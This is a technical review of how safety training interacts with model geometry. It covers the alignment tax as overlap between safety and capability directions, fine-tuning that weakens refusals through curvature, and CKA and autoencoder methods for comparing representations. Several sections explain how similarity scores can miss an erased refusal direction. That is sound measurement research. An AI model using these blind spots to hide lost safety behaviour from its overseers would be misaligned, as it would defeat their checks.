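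Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, keep the sign when they derive the cost of one training step to a model's reasoning. With a step size of η, a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r, both taken with respect to the weights,

cost to reasoning = −η (g_s · g_r) + terms of order η²

If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the safety step causes no first-order loss. A signed quantity also fits the observation in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) that the alignment tax is sometimes negative.

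### Many small overlaps

The tax rate for a large set of capabilities can be high even if v is nearly perpendicular to each of them. Suppose there are 1,000 random capability directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each has a cosine with v of about 0.016, positive or negative, and captures about 0.024 per cent of v's squared length. Together they span a 1,000-dimensional subspace, which captures an average of 1000/4096, or 24 per cent. The angle between v and this subspace is therefore about 60 degrees, even though the individual cosines are no larger than expected by chance.

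Holding all 1,000 capabilities fixed would still leave √(1 − 0.24), or 87 per cent, of the possible safety gain. If the developer instead moved straight along v, each capability would change by about 0.016B, up or down. Roughly half would improve, so the average change would be close to zero. The 24 per cent comes from adding the squares of these changes, which cannot cancel, so it does not mean that the model loses 24 per cent of its capability.

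Squaring the overlaps would be appropriate if training had already brought each capability to a peak. Moving either way along a capability's direction c would then lower its score by about ½κ(c · δ)², where κ is the curvature along c. If the capability directions were perpendicular and had equal curvature, a shift of Bv would lower the scores by ½κB²τ in total, and the effects of small overlaps would add up without cancelling. But Young defines capability directions by gradients, which are zero at a peak, so this case would need directions defined by curvature instead.

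### How the tax should change with model size

Young divides the overlap between safety and each capability into two parts. The intrinsic part, γ, is the cosine that would remain in a model with unlimited dimensions, because the data or the tasks themselves connect the two. The packing part arises because the model has to fit many features into limited space. If m′ capabilities have no intrinsic overlap with safety and their directions are random,

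τ ≈ (γ₁² + γ₂² + …) + m′/d

For example, suppose one capability has an intrinsic cosine of 0.3 with safety and 400 others have a cosine of zero. The formula gives a tax rate of about 0.19 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.11 with 16,384. More dimensions would bring the rate towards 0.09, which Young calls the irreducible tax. The packing part stays constant if the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and shrinks only if it grows more slowly.

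One could test this by measuring the squared cosine for the same task in models of increasing width. Young expects it to fall as 1/d for arithmetic and translation, but to level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. For instance, persuasive and manipulative writing both require a model of the reader's beliefs, and extra dimensions would not remove that connection.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* offers some support for the packing rate. In its toy model, squared overlaps between strongly represented features shrink in proportion to 1/width. But the directions are not random. Important features may have smaller overlaps than the rest, and if a model has too many features, some of them must have larger overlaps. The tax on a safety feature could therefore be above or below m′/d.

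Young's general proof also requires the number of capabilities multiplied by the largest chance overlap to be below 1. With 1,000 directions, even the typical overlap of 0.016 gives a product of about 16, so the condition fails. The 24 per cent figure still holds because the average for random directions does not depend on this proof.

Estimation error is a more serious problem for the proposed test. Two directions of pure noise also have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so a failed measurement would produce the same downward trend as a genuine packing overlap. One could check for this by estimating the cosine twice in the same model from separate sets of prompts, because a real overlap should recur with the same sign.

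The sign could also change as models grow. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared benchmark scores between consecutive model sizes within a family. Below a critical size, truthfulness scores fell as reasoning scores rose, and above it both rose. The critical size depended on width, architecture and training data, and the Qwen3 models showed no such trade-off at any size tested. These are correlations between scores, not measurements of angles or of safety training. But if a cosine rose from −0.2 to 0.2 as models grew, its square would fall to 0 and then rise again, which fits neither pattern Young describes.

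### Layers, budgets and missing experiments

The equations assume that a shift has linear effects, and they model one average shift at one layer. But training changes the model's weights, which shifts activations differently for each prompt and layer. Young acknowledges that an average can describe benchmark scores but not the worst case, such as a prompt written to defeat the safety training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about applying findings on activations to weights. Removing a small subspace from the activations during fine-tuning kept a model from learning broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training data. Removing it from the weight gradients did not prevent this, although the two experiments also trained different parts of the model.

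The uniform budget also matters because a model's outputs respond more to some shifts than to others. The Fisher information matrix F describes this sensitivity, and a small shift δ changes the output probabilities by about ½δᵀFδ. Young replaces F with a single average value, so the allowed shifts form a sphere. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues apply the same quadratic formula to weights and find that the updates that keep safety loss within a limit form an ellipsoid.

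Young's correction is to multiply v and c by F^(−1/2) before measuring the angle. Suppose v is (1, 1)/√2, c is (1, −1)/√2, and F has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The corrected vectors point along (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.6, so the tax rate rises from 0 under the uniform budget to 0.36. Another advantage of the corrected angle is that it doesn't change if one stretches the coordinates and adjusts the next layer to match.

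Young reports no experiment and presents the theory's agreement with earlier findings as illustration, not evidence. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found unequal losses across tasks, as the theory would predict. After preference training on questions about financial filings, a 4-billion-parameter model lost 0.55 percentage points of accuracy at extracting fields, 3.52 at writing structured tool calls and 30 at sorting queries into categories. But Yuan measured no angles and did not train for safety, and the losses may reflect how much each task's answer format differed from the training data. A proper test would compute the angles before training the model for safety, then compare the predicted losses with the actual ones.

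Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study how fine-tuning on a few examples alters unrelated behaviour. For a least-squares objective, they prove a lower bound on this side effect that also depends on overlap, in this case between the changes in output that small changes to the model's weights can produce. Their result does not establish that the angles in Young's theory predict the losses of a safety-trained language model.

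### How curvature could undo a right angle

An angle measured before training may change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) develops this objection for the opposite case, in which a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmless data and its refusals weaken. The same mathematics would apply if safety training drifted into directions important for capability.

The argument concerns weights, and F now measures how sharply the model's responses to safety prompts depend on them. The sensitive subspace contains the k directions with the largest eigenvalues of F, meaning those along which a small weight change alters these responses most. A random update in n weights would have an average of k/n of its squared length in that subspace, which is negligible when n is in the billions. Since fine-tuning on harmless data often does weaken refusals, the paper rejects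 random updates as a model of training and assumes three conditions instead:

- Nearly all of the sensitivity lies in the k-dimensional subspace.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to that subspace at the start.
- As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the subspace at a rate of at least γ, a coupling constant unrelated to Young's γ.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the weights x and y both start at 0, safety depends only on x, and the fine-tuning loss is −y + axy, with a > 0. The first update raises y and doesn't change x. Once y is positive, reducing x reduces the loss, so training starts to lower x as well. After a short time t, y is about t and x is about −at²/2. If the safety loss is ½λx², it is then about λa²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

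The general derivation expands the weights θ around their starting point θ₀, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, by the second condition. The next term does, by the third condition, so the movement into the subspace grows as t². Safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Projecting the first gradient away from the sensitive subspace would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss.

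The paper's proof that this loss is inevitable under its conditions has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the lower bound can be negative. In the two-weight model, if safety depends on x + ay²/2 instead of x alone, all three conditions still hold at the start, but the two terms almost cancel along the path that training takes, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸. Curvature can therefore push training into harmful directions, but these conditions do not guarantee it.

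The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cover only part of the argument. One experiment estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions held most of the sensitivity. An estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration comes from the estimation method.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and calculated how strongly each weight change, ΔW, overlapped with the sensitive directions (ΔWᵀ F ΔW, with ΔW written as a single vector). When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers generally produced higher overlap than ordinary data. In Llama, those three datasets raised average harmfulness from 1.11 to between 3.65 and 4.51 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 to 1.77 for the ordinary datasets.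 A set of 100 instruction examples selected for their damaging gradients was an exception, with harmfulness of 3.70 but no clearly higher overlap. The pattern disappeared under LoRA, which restricts each update to a few directions.

This overlap score increases with the square of the update's length, so a larger update can score higher without pointing closer to the sensitive subspace. The score also measures only the finished update, so it cannot show whether training began at a right angle to that subspace and then turned toward it. The researchers did not measure γ, which they considered too computationally demanding, and did not check whether safety loss grows as t⁴.

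*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares sensitivity on safety prompts with sensitivity on science questions, which serves as a useful control. The leading direction held 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27 per cent for science. Additional safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so the model's safety behaviour was not especially sensitive when fine-tuning began. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science. Sensitive directions mapped before fine-tuning could therefore be badly out of date afterwards. By contrast, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning preserves the geometric structure of the loss on harmful content.

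Guo and colleagues also selected training examples that two existing methods ranked as least in conflict with safety. In five of six comparisons, training on these examples weakened refusals less than training on random ones, but refusals weakened substantially in all six. This result is equally compatible with drift caused by curvature and with a small initial overlap that selecting by rank did not remove.

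*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small language model, then resumed training it on data like its original training data. It separately measured the first- and second-order effects of each resumed training step on the fine-tuning loss. The second-order effect mattered more when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated on a narrow task. This is evidence that curvature affects how quickly training undoes a learned behaviour, though the experiment did not measure drift into a safety subspace.

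*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes instead that later training pulls a model back along a persistent direction established early in its history. An update could then have a harmful component from the first step, even without curvature. Measuring the gradient's overlap with the sensitive subspace throughout fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations, because the overlap must start near zero and then grow if the curvature argument is correct.

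## Simulated networks in which the shared features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so when two models get a low similarity score, researchers can't check whether they represent different features or the same features in a different arrangement. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the features, knows which ones two networks share, and can check the score against that knowledge.

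The method comes from Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition. Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the network had to compress the features and then reconstruct them. Superposition appeared only in networks whose last step set negative values to zero. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the warning applies to the later simulations too.

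### The same features in different arrangements

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, use this setting to test similarity scores. A network has m neurons and represents n features, with n larger than m. Its activation y is a linear mixture of the feature strengths z:

y = A z

The columns of A are the feature directions. Two networks with identical features receive the same z for each input but may have different matrices, A_a and A_b. Liu and colleagues compare the two networks using linear CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA, a method from neuroscience, measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities between the two networks.

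For inputs i and j, the inner product of the activations is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ,  where G = AᵀA

G is the Gram matrix of the feature directions, which holds their inner products. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are white, which means that they have a mean of zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. Over a large number of inputs d, the matrix ZZᵀ, where Z holds the feature strengths for all inputs, is then close to d times the identity matrix. The numerator of CKA becomes

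Tr(ZᵀG_aZ ZᵀG_bZ) = Tr(ZZᵀG_a ZZᵀG_b) ≈ d² Tr(G_aG_b)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The same substitution in the denominator cancels the d², which leaves the cosine between the two Gram matrices:

CKA ≈ Tr(G_aG_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

RSA approaches the same value because the average similarity between different inputs is close to zero. Both scores therefore depend on how each network arranges its features, even when the networks have identical features.

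Four features in two neurons are enough to show the effect. Suppose network A's neurons compute f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄, while network B's compute f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄. If the features are independent and rare, two of them seldom occur together, and a later layer can recover all four from either network. For example, A's first neuron is positive when f₁ is present and negative when f₂ is present. Each network's Gram matrix has four 1s on its diagonal, four −1s off it, and 0s everywhere else. The −1s are in different places in the two matrices, so the only nonzero entries that match are on the diagonal, and CKA is 4/8, or 0.5.

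With many features and independent random directions, the score can be much lower. Suppose every direction has length one. The n diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are then 1, so their products add n to the numerator. The roughly n² other entries have an average square of 1/m, the chance level for random directions in m dimensions. These entries are unrelated between the two networks, so their products average zero in the numerator, but their squares add n²/m to the denominator.

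expected CKA ≈ n / (n + n²/m) = m / (m + n)

For m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the diagonal contributes 10,000 to the denominator and the other entries contribute about 100,000. Two networks with identical features would therefore score 10,000/110,000, or about 0.09, which is the highest score that sharing features can produce here. Two networks with no features in common would score close to 0, given enough inputs (small samples inflate CKA).

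The features can survive this level of compression. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a random mixture of n features into m neurons preserves them if at most k are active at once and m is at least some constant times k ln(n/k). With 10,000 features and 100 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 460, less than half of the 1,000 neurons in the example.

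Liu and colleagues checked the formula with 1,000 simulated features, of which between 2 and 64 were active on each input. For each network size, they drew 200 pairs of random matrices and averaged the scores. CKA, RSA and the accuracy of a linear regression from one network to the other all followed the predicted curves.

Compression only partly explains the low scores. If m equals n, a random matrix almost always has an inverse, so a linear readout can recover every feature, yet the formula gives 0.5. Two networks whose feature directions were orthogonal and equally long would score 1. CKA falls because the directions overlap differently in the two networks, and superposition makes some overlap unavoidable.

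### When sharing fewer features raises the score

The reduction in CKA depends on the number of neurons, so CKA can't reliably rank pairs of networks by how many features they share. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each and varied the proportion they shared from 70 to 100 per cent. They kept the number of neurons in network A fixed and varied the number in network B from one third of A's to the same as A's. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, a result they call rank inversion.

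The reasoning behind the random-direction formula extends to this case. If each network has l features and a fraction u of them are shared,

expected CKA ≈ u × √(m_a / (m_a + l)) × √(m_b / (m_b + l))

In one of their settings, 50 features are active at once and network A has about 450 neurons. If network B has about 150 neurons, its smallest size, and shares all 1,000 features with A, the formula gives 0.20. If B has 450 neurons but shares only 700 features with A, the formula gives 0.22.

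Two language models can therefore have a low CKA even if they share the same safety features. Both could have the same features for harmful requests and refusal, but the directions of those features could overlap differently with the other feature directions in each model. Comparisons across model sizes are especially hard to interpret. Larger networks tend to score as more similar to one another, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because they compress their features less.

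A high CKA would not establish that two models share a particular safety feature either. If two networks each had 10,000 equally strong features and we removed one from the second network, such as the feature for refusal, the expected score would change by less than one part in ten thousand. Fitting a separate probe for harm to each model would test more directly whether both represent harm.

The random case fits comparisons between separately trained models better than comparisons of one model before and after further training, because further training starts from the model's existing arrangement of features. But it could still rearrange those features without deleting any. If it changed network A's pairing of the four features to network B's, CKA would fall from 1 to 0.5, and a researcher using CKA to measure stability might wrongly conclude that a safety feature had been lost.

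### Matching neurons one to one

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) study neuron matching, a stricter kind of score, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Neuron matching pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that the average correlation is as high as possible. Unlike CKA, this score changes when the activations rotate. If one network's neurons hold f₁ and f₂ and the other's hold (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, CKA is 1 but the matching score is 0.71.

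When the features are white (uncorrelated, with equal variance), the correlation between two neurons is the cosine between their mixing weights. If each neuron in the first network represents a single feature and each neuron in the second mixes n features equally, the best match has a correlation of 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. Correlations also fall when both networks mix features but group them differently. If one network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, all with equal weights, matched neurons share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

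To find out whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained toy networks to compress 64 features, each active on 10 per cent of inputs, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random starting points. The two networks of each size arranged their shared features differently. Almost every neuron's mix of features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network.

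### Recovering the features before comparing them

If the arrangement distorts the score, one remedy is to recover the features first. Longon and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each toy network's activations, giving each autoencoder 64 latents (dictionary entries), one for each true feature. They then matched latents instead of neurons.

Replacing a few neurons with many mostly inactive latents could by itself change the matching score. As a control, Longon and colleagues matched a randomly initialised autoencoder on one network with the trained autoencoder on the other. This tests whether extra dimensions and sparsity are enough to produce a high score, but it doesn't show how two random autoencoders would score against each other.

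For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, matching trained latents gave a much higher score than matching neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score approached the correct value of 1. Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to errors in the autoencoders' reconstructions.

The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that these two networks shared few features, because each could represent only some of the 64 and may have kept a different set. If so, the lower score could be the more accurate one. The autoencoders' latents tracked the true features better than the neurons did at every network size, which supports this explanation because it shows that the autoencoders had not simply failed. Comparing only the features that both networks represented would show whether the explanation is right.

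Liu and colleagues tested recovery with linear regression instead of neuron matching. They first trained pairs of networks whose encoders had access to the true features during training, with 1,024 features and either 32 or 64 active at once. Predicting one network's activations from the other's became less accurate as compression increased, but predictions from the recovered features stayed nearly perfect until there were too few neurons for compressed sensing to work. Autoencoders trained only on the activations did almost as well in the range where recovery was possible. However, Liu and colleagues had given these autoencoders the correct number of features and the number active at once, neither of which a researcher knows for a language model.

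Results on pretrained networks are more mixed. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of the image classifiers ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 from different starting points. Matching latents instead of neurons raised the score at both layers tested in ViT-B/16 and at the deeper layer in ResNet50, but lowered it at ResNet50's intermediate layer. They suggest that this layer's features may already be simple enough for the autoencoder's errors to outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but they could not test it because the networks' features are not known.

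Replacing both sets of neurons with latents also usually made linear regression worse, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders add up. Replacing only the source network's neurons generally improved it. The same substitution improved predictions of people's brain responses to images by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for ViT-B/16, although neither autoencoder was trained on brain data.

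Liu and colleagues compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two families of vision model, across 630 pairs. The paper's abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only vision models. In most pairs, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. The training method makes this result more likely, because they trained the two autoencoders jointly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's as well as from its own. The latents were therefore trained to predict the other model's activations, and they had twice as many dimensions as the raw activations and a non-linear step. They could do better than a linear regression on the raw activations even if superposition had played no part.

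Other researchers have also found higher similarity after this kind of recovery. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared which inputs were nearest neighbours in different models, and found that the neighbours usually agreed more closely in the autoencoders' latents than in the original activations. Some image models trained on more than one kind of data were exceptions.

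### Are real arrangements random?

Independent random directions are close to a worst case for CKA. In superposition n is larger than m, so the formula m/(m + n) gives less than 0.5. Yet *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports linear CKA above 0.5 for many pairs of independently trained language models. The models could arrange their features in related ways, or a few shared directions with very high variance could dominate the score, since real features are not white.

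Correlated features make networks more likely to adopt similar arrangements. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Because the words were the features, the correlations were realistic and the features were still known. When compression was strong, or when training penalised large weights, words that occur together got overlapping directions. For instance, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

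The best solution for a purely linear network keeps the m directions along which the data vary most. The data alone determine its Gram matrix, so two such networks would have a CKA of 1 however much they compressed their features. Language models trained on similar text probably fall between this case and the random one, so it is hard to say how much superposition lowers any particular score.

Lan, Torr and colleagues looked for shared arrangements directly in language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They paired latents from two models' autoencoders when both latents responded to the same tokens, then compared how the paired directions were arranged relative to one another. For one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a score based on the best linear alignment of the two sets was 0.70, compared with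 0.009 when they paired latents at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Independent arrangements would have scored near the random level, so these models arrange some features alike. But the researchers usually left out about 80 per cent of the pairs, including those that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top tokens in common.

### How well autoencoders recover features

The correction depends on the quality of the autoencoders, which simulations can also test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the result. When every feature was equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues also used TopK autoencoders and equally common simulated features, so their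 recovery results come from an unusually favourable case.

In language models, some features are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies of their simulated features in a similar way, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had found the right features. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. A feature for a rare kind of harmful request could therefore be missing from both models' dictionaries, and comparing the dictionaries would give no information about it.

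Autoencoders can also produce features that the network does not have. In the simulations of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), autoencoders that allowed too few latents to be active at once merged correlated features, even when the true directions were orthogonal. If harmful requests in the training text often concern chemistry, such an autoencoder might learn one direction that mixes harmfulness with chemistry, and the cosine between that direction and a chemistry direction would be too high. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran larger simulations with correlated and hierarchical features and found that one type of autoencoder used the overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features.

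Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Only 29 per cent of latents from a run on 50 million tokens had a strict match in a run on 500 million, although the two reconstructed the activations about equally well. A similar match rate between two different models would therefore be no evidence that their features differ. Comparing safety features this way requires a noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate by training two autoencoders on the same model and matching their latents.

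An alternative is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models, so no matching is necessary. But according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features rather than features that only one model has. They could therefore miss a refusal feature that exists in only one of the two models. The paper's modified version reserves part of the dictionary for each model alone, and it isolated model-specific features better.

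## Controlled tests of CKA and cosine similarity

Simulations show that superposition can lower CKA even between networks with identical features. The true features of a trained network are unknown, but researchers can change its activations in a known way and see how the score responds. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes two standards for judging a similarity measure. The score should change when the activations lose information that matters for a task (sensitivity) and stay the same when nothing important has changed (specificity). CKA can fail to meet either standard, and it can also give high scores to unrelated data.

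### Low CKA with unchanged behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, study what happens when some activations move and the rest stay where they are. They take a centred set of activations and make a copy. In the copy, they leave a subset S in place and move every other activation a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

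CKA → [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √D

- ρ is the fraction of activations that stay in place. The first factor is 1 if half of them stay, and close to 0 if very few do.
- The second factor compares the centre of S with a typical activation x. It is small if S was centred near the middle of the original data.
- D is the effective number of dimensions, the same quantity that gave the chance baseline for unevenly spread vectors. It is large if the original activations varied about equally in many directions.

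When c is very large, the copy's Gram matrix mostly shows which activations moved and which did not. CKA then measures how much of the original arrangement this division explains, which is usually little.

Davari and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from an identical cube shifted by 1.1 along the first axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. Half the points stayed in place, so the first factor is 1. The squared distance from the overall centre was 0.30 for the centre of each cube and about 84 for a typical point, and D was about 986. The formula therefore gives a limit of 0.11. In the experiment, CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube had not moved relative to one another.

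A single outlier can have the same effect. Moving every activation but one is equivalent to moving that one in the opposite direction, because CKA centres the data. With 10,000 activations, a D of 100, and the unmoved activation at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 10, or 0.001.

Such a shift need not affect the network's output. It has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement. If a flat boundary separates S from the other activations, one can also choose a direction that preserves both the boundary and its margins. Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved a subset without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to about 0, yet one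 linear classifier could label both the original and the altered activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image's activation also lowered CKA drastically, but only when it moved much farther, so a mild outlier would lower CKA less than the limit suggests.

Safety training could plausibly cause a shift of this kind by moving the activations for harmful prompts further from those for harmless prompts, without changing the arrangement within each group. Harmful prompts would then be at least as easy to identify from their activations as before, but CKA between the old and new activations would fall, which could be mistaken for damage to the safety feature.

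In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original's.

| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the grid of CKA scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the network with high CKA between all layers, training had moved part of one image class far from the other images. This fits the theorem, because a group of images that lies far from the rest in two layers dominates both Gram matrices and makes them similar.

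These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter them. They urge particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from the internet. A developer comparing successive versions of the same model is in a better position, but should still check whether a few prompts or one group of prompts account for a change in the score.

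### High CKA after a loss of information

CKA can also stay high when important information disappears, which is a more serious problem for safety research. Ding and colleagues showed this with 768-dimensional activations from the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted them one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews.

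They used the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points to decide when a change in the score was large enough to count. They compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best between the two sets and takes a weighted average of the correlations.

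| Measure | Components deleted before the change counted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CKA did not register a change until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

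The formula for CKA explains why. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, then deleting some components and comparing the result with the original gives

CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² over the components kept / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

Squaring the variances gives the strongest components most of the weight. Suppose a layer has 10 strong components with a variance of 100 each and 1,000 weak ones with a variance of 1 each. The weak components hold half of the total variance, but deleting all 1,000 lowers CKA only to 0.995. Deleting one weak component lowers it to 0.999995.

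Refusal may depend on a weak component like those in the example. If the single direction that Arditi and colleagues erased were such a component, CKA between that layer's activations before and after the erasure would be almost exactly 1, even though the model had stopped refusing.

Mixing harmful and harmless prompts increases the variance along the refusal direction, because the two groups have different averages there. If the groups were equally large and their averages were 8 units apart, the variance would rise from 1 to 17, but erasing the direction would still leave CKA at about 0.999. A high CKA between activations from before and after further training is therefore not evidence that refusal has survived.

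Ding and colleagues also tested whether similarity on ordinary inputs predicts behaviour on unusual ones, which matters for safety because attackers look for unusual prompts. They used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of misleading examples ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. For each model, they measured how much its activations on ordinary examples differed from those of the model that did best on the misleading ones. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy on the misleading examples was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. In two harder tests, where the models also differed in their original training, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

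### High CKA between unrelated data

CKA can also be high for two unrelated sets of activations when there are few samples relative to the number of units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrate this with random data in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

Suppose each of N samples has P independent random values with variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is the squared length of one sample, which is close to P. The other entries average 0 and are typically about √P in size. When we compare two unrelated sets, the diagonal entries contribute about NP² to the numerator of CKA, while the products of the other entries tend to cancel. The denominator is about NP² + N²P, so CKA is roughly P/(P + N). Murphy and colleagues give a slightly more exact approximation that also covers sets with different numbers of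 units, P₁ and P₂.

expected CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √[(P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)]

For 300 samples and 4,096 units in each set, the CKA expected by chance is 4096/4397, or about 0.93. If two models given the same 300 harmful prompts had a CKA of 0.93, that would not be evidence that they represent harm in nearly the same way, because random numbers would score just as high. Lowering the chance score to 0.1 would take about 37,000 prompts.

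Real activations are spread unevenly across dimensions, which lowers the chance score. If the effective number of dimensions D were 64, the same reasoning would give about 64/(64 + 300), or 0.18. Researchers seldom know the right baseline in advance, but they can measure it by shuffling the rows of one matrix. This breaks the pairing of rows by prompt but leaves the number of samples and the spread of the activations unchanged.

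It is also possible to remove the bias from the formula. Since the inflation comes from the diagonal entries, the debiased version sets them to zero and adjusts the centring to match. For i ≠ j,

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(N − 2) − (sum of column j)/(N − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((N − 1)(N − 2))

where the sums also leave out the original diagonal. Debiased CKA is the cosine between K̃ and the corresponding matrix L̃ for the other set. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this version in an update to their original paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that the biased one has continued to appear in publications.

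They used both ordinary and debiased CKA to compare the layers of two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. For functional MRI, which records blood flow, they used 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order of images than for a shuffled order. For magnetic recordings, it was the same for both orders, so the apparent similarity had nothing to do with which image a person was seeing. Debiased CKA was about zero for all shuffled data. With the correct order, it was positive but small for some visual areas in the MRI data and showed no similarity in the magnetic recordings.

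In comparisons of one model before and after training, the bias and the insensitivity to weak components both push the score towards 1, which can make the model look more stable than it is. Debiasing corrects the bias but not the insensitivity.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

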